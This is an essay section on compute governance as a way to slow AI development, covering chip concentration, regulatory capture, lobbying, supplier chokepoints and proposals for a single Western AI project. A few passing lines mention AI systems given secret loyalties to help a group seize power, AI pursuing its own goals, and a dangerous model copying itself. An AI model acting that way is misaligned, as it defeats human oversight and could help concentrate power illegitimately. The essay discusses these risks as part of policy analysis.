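The cost of new capabilities rises even as the requirements for old ones fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the most compute-intensive models use about five times more training compute each year. If the trend continues until 2030, such models could use roughly 3,000 times more than today's. At that fivefold yearly growth, the cost of a frontier training run grows almost 13-fold in two years if the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.4-fold a year, as in the *Meek Models* calculation.

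Few companies can keep up with that, and the leading developers' share of the world's chips has been rising. Chip production also remains concentrated. Barnett thinks AI chips are unlikely to be made without today's huge factories any time soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. He expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

As the cost of frontier training rises, control over compute gives more control over who reaches a new capability first. Better methods then reduce the compute needed to reproduce that capability, so it becomes harder to limit who else can develop it. During a slowdown, the frontier stops moving away from smaller developers while the compute they need to match it keeps falling, which weakens the leverage that comes from controlling compute.

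## Dangers of relying on concentrated power

People who hope to slow AI by controlling compute have a reason to keep the number of frontier developers small, because each new developer is another company to persuade or supervise. But a government can also use its power over dangerous training runs to stop harmless ones, and a company that helps write the limits may shape them to keep competitors out.

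### Rules that protect the largest companies

Any rule with a fixed cost favours large companies. Audits and reports costing each developer $10 million a year would equal 0.02 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but a tenth of a start-up's $100 million budget. Belfield (2024) replies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a rule based on training compute reaches only the few companies that can afford a frontier training run, and that compliance would add little to the cost of that run.

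That protects small companies as long as they stay small. A start-up trying to reach the frontier would have more trouble, especially under a cap on the share of compute used for research, because new developers have few customers and use most of their compute for research. With 100,000 H100e and a 15 percent cap, a newcomer could put only 15,000 into capability research. Under the same cap, OpenAI could have used about 260,000 at the end of 2025, and it had customers for the rest. A regulator could instead give every developer the same absolute limit. That would let newcomers catch up, but a slowdown would then depend on more companies.

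Large companies may also gain influence over the officials who regulate them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had an outsized role in shaping White House policy on AI and China, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The government issued its rule on rented chips within days of his resignation. The timing suggests that one executive's standing can affect chip policy, though officials may already have been preparing the rule.

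### Governments that control chips

Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of compute could help a government suppress dissent or entrench inequality, as centralised power often has. They also warn that an attacker could hijack a mechanism for switching off chips remotely, and that a central record of who computes what would attract spies. Rivals could learn from leaked details of a frontier model how much they would have to invest to copy it.

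A government can act quickly against a single developer. In June 2026, the US administration told Anthropic to restrict access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it later lifted the restrictions, according to Kommersant's *FT* (2026). It used export controls and cited cybersecurity, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). The concern may have been justified, but officials could use the same power against a company they disliked. A company that loses a few months of sales may never recover the money in court.

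Kommersant also mentions reports that the administration was discussing taking stakes in leading AI companies. A government that owned shares would profit from the companies' growth and have less reason to slow them.

Control of chips gives a government power over other countries too. Business Standard reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips affects data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Belfield would go further and let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would make it harder for developers to escape to countries without such rules, but it would also let the countries that supply chips decide which laws others must pass.

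Most proposals for monitoring compute concern companies and would collect little information about private individuals. But as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, governments might have to watch small clusters or, as MIRI's treaty proposes, researchers. Enforcement is likely to become more intrusive the longer a slowdown lasts.

### What delay costs

The Institute for Progress says more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It does not estimate how much of this a slowdown would delay, and nobody knows how many cures depend on the next generation of models.

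If the risk of catastrophe is small, the case for delay depends on how much is lost by waiting. Gan assumes a loss of 0.25 percent a month, and at that rate some delay is worthwhile even if the risk is only 5 percent. If the loss were 0.5 percent a month, delay would still be worthwhile at a risk of 10 percent, but not at 5 percent.

People disagree about how harmful it would be to delay AI partly because they expect to live for different lengths of time. A patient with a 50 percent chance of surviving the year has an almost 6 percent chance of dying in each month spent waiting for a cure. A young, healthy person loses much less by waiting and has more years of life to lose in a catastrophe.

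The harm to medicine and science also depends on the rule. A cap on capability research lets developers keep serving hospitals and laboratories, and may leave more compute for them. It would also spare most specialised scientific models, if they need as little compute as AlphaFold 2 did, but it would still delay cures that require better general-purpose models. A limit on chip production is cruder because it raises the price of compute for every use, including medical research.

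Without a plan for slowing AI, politicians could choose a worse way to slow it in a crisis. The Institute for Progress warns that if serious harms appear, politicians may turn to drastic measures such as banning new data centres. Such a ban would slow research but also deprive people of computing they could use to solve other problems. Local opposition to data centres is already strong. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

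### How the few can resist

Concentration gives each company a stronger reason to resist costly rules. If a rule cost the AI industry $10 billion a year and five companies shared the loss equally, each would lose $2 billion a year and could profitably spend hundreds of millions to defeat the rule. Split equally among 5,000 companies, the loss would be $2 million each, and each company would prefer that the others paid for the campaign. The suppliers that are hardest to replace also tend to make the largest profits, so they can afford a long campaign.

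The companies' actual political spending is still small compared with their revenue.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's federal lobbying | $6.0 million | January to September 2026 |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying | $5.6 million | January to September 2026 |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying | $3.8 million | January to September 2026 |
| AI super PACs in congressional races | $79 million | 2026 election cycle |

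The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI combine first-half spending from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter spending from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia reports its lobbying under a different accounting rule, so its figure is not strictly comparable. All three companies spent record quarterly amounts on lobbying between July and September. Even so, Anthropic spent less than 0.02 percent of its revenue this way over the nine months, and it could spend far more if a law threatened its research.

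The companies do not all want the same regulation. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, have formed two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and an affiliated group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic bars that group from spending its donations on election campaigns, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

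The money has not reliably won elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to a critic of data centres. By late October, Sledge found, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which suggests they knew how unpopular AI had become.

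Lobbying over the details of a rule attracts less public attention than an election campaign and may work better. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by PYMNTS, says the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry. They also bargain with governments. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed cooperating with the US government in return for lighter regulation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Exame also points out that a company's lobbying budget does not show whether its lobbying changed any decision.

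The most consequential refusal so far has come from President Trump. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he rejected a slowdown and said that whoever won with AI would win overall (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and regulation as a threat to the American lead. Trump's allies call the executives' warnings exaggerated or self-serving, and Congress is divided and inactive.

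The Trump administration may also resist a cap imposed by California. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026). But his support in Congress on this issue is weak. Five months earlier, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on such laws.

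### Competitors, suppliers and the cost of a mistake

When competitors at the same stage of production merge or cooperate closely (horizontal integration), AI development becomes easier to slow, because customers have no other supplier. It becomes harder to slow when one company takes over several stages, such as designing chips, running data centres and training models (vertical integration), because fewer companies can then refuse to supply AI developers.

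A simple calculation shows how much the structure can matter. Suppose each decision-maker has a 60 percent chance of stopping AI development when a stop is necessary and a 5 percent chance of stopping it by mistake, and that they all decide independently. If any one of five successive suppliers can halt development, the chance of a halt is

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

where $p$ is each supplier's chance of stopping. If five competing developers must all stop, the chance is $p^5$. The percentages are invented, but the order of the results does not depend much on them.

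| Who must decide to stop | Necessary stop happens | Mistaken stop happens |
|---|---|---|
| One company that does everything | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of five successive suppliers | 99% | 23% |
| All of five competing developers | 8% | Almost never |
| Two of three members of a panel | 65% | 0.7% |

The chain of separate suppliers is the arrangement most likely to stop dangerous development, but also by far the most likely to stop development by mistake. Real suppliers are less independent than the calculation assumes. For example, Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC all bought shares in Anthropic, so they would share in its losses. Most suppliers could only delay development, because their customers would look for substitutes.

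The industry is becoming more vertically integrated. Neither Nvidia nor a cloud company could slow Google's AI development, because Google has its own chips and data centres. Anthropic's chip purchases will leave its cloud providers with less control over its research. Competition authorities usually object more to mergers between competitors than to vertical ones, so their enforcement tends to preserve a vertically integrated industry, which is harder to slow.

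Mistakes at a chokepoint also affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) warn that concentrated computing creates single points of failure, where one breakdown harms everyone who depends on the system. A bad decision could do similar damage. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" on 20 November 2026 for American companies that build data centres abroad (*Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026). If he carried out the threat, one official would change the plans of most of the world's largest chip owners.

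In the calculation, a panel reduces both kinds of mistake if its members judge independently. It would also decide more slowly, which could matter if a dangerous model were already copying itself.

### Whether fewer developers race less

In Gan's model, total risk rises with each added lab. But Vipra and Myers West think concentration can encourage haste, because the leading cloud companies defend their position by releasing products before they are ready. Both could be right, since a single developer would have no rival to race, but a few powerful developers may race hard against each other.

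In an essay on combining the most advanced Western AI work in one project, Davidson and Hadshar expect less racing among Western developers, but perhaps not much less. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition also benefits safety because rival companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

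The effect on the race with China is even less certain. Combining Western compute could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response or try harder to steal the project's models, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. A project created to beat China might also be politically difficult to pause.

Belfield argues for a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by technology companies or single nations. Several governments would share control, which should make it harder for any one of them to misuse the project. The partners would begin with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects over time and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

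Davidson and Hadshar object mainly that a single project would be hard to check. No other Western developer would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group could more easily give the project's AI systems secret loyalties and use them to seize power. The project would also have no competitive reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have less capable AI with which to resist. Designers could require the project to license its models to many companies and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies, but it might ignore these policies once it was powerful enough.

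Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. Their conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous AI itself is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 percent, so a single project could lower that risk by at most 10 percentage points. Someone who accepted Gan's 75 percent scenario might tolerate a considerable risk of dictatorship to avoid it. Davidson and Hadshar also say they could be wrong if only a single project could protect its models from theft.

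### The case for dispersing control

Some critics object to concentration whether or not it helps to slow AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a few companies now practise a kind of "private governance", in which their contracts and technical decisions determine what research people can do, which applications work together and who loses access. He thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively appeal them.

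Marciniak's strongest point for AI safety is that universities without large amounts of compute cannot reproduce or test companies' claims about frontier models, and if they rely on those companies for chips, they depend on the firms they are supposed to examine. He does not claim that concentration by itself violates anyone's rights, and his review does not measure its overall effect.

He recommends public research computing, services that make it easy to switch providers, a voice for workers, and rights of appeal. Most of these would not make AI harder to slow, because they spread the use and scrutiny of AI more than its development. Public computing is the exception, because a publicly funded cluster large enough to check claims about frontier AI might also be able to train powerful models as methods improve. Governments could reduce this risk by giving researchers access to existing models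 for testing and limiting large training runs on the public machines.

### Safeguards and what they leave

The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues propose is to limit rules to large clusters of AI chips and exclude consumer devices and ordinary computing. In 2022, AI data-centre chips made up less than one percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. At the cloud prices they assume, training a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP would have cost about $520 million in early 2024, far more than individuals or universities could afford.

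A narrow scope is hard to maintain for long. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same training run will cost under $100 million in 2029 and about $18 million in 2034. Regulators could raise the compute threshold to keep exempting small companies, but as methods improve, they would have to lower it to keep covering the same capability. Even at the slowest estimated rate of improvement, a rule that still covered the same capability after four years would apply to training runs costing little more than $1 million, which start-ups and some university labs could afford.

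To protect privacy, regulators could check the identity only of customers who buy large amounts of computing, using records that cloud companies already have, such as chip-hours and how the chips are connected. Sastry and colleagues also hope for hardware that reports whether a computation followed the rules and reveals nothing else. Nuclear warhead inspectors have developed similar methods. If the technology worked for AI, it would reduce spying and leaks, but a government could still choose an abusive rule and check compliance with it.

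Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and leave lesser harms to fines and lawsuits. They also want regulators to review every control at least once a year. None of their five principles requires a control to expire, so officials could keep a bad rule through every review. An expiry date would force lawmakers to renew the rule or let it end. But developers would also know when they could resume development, and they might stockpile chips for that day, which is another reason to end a restriction in stages.

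The Institute for Progress adds that a policy should have few downsides if the feared risks never appear, should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. These criteria favour preparation, such as better verification methods, over an immediate cap. They are less useful once a government decides it needs a cap, because any regulator strong enough to enforce one would also give others a reason to try to take control of it.

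For that reason, the legal safeguards matter most. Sastry and colleagues propose public consultation on new rules, protection for whistle-blowers, independent inspectors, public reports and the right to challenge decisions in court. These would address two dangers that Marciniak describes, secrecy and the lack of appeal. But these safeguards could not make a chokepoint easier to replace, and they would protect people only as long as whoever controlled the chips obeyed the courts.
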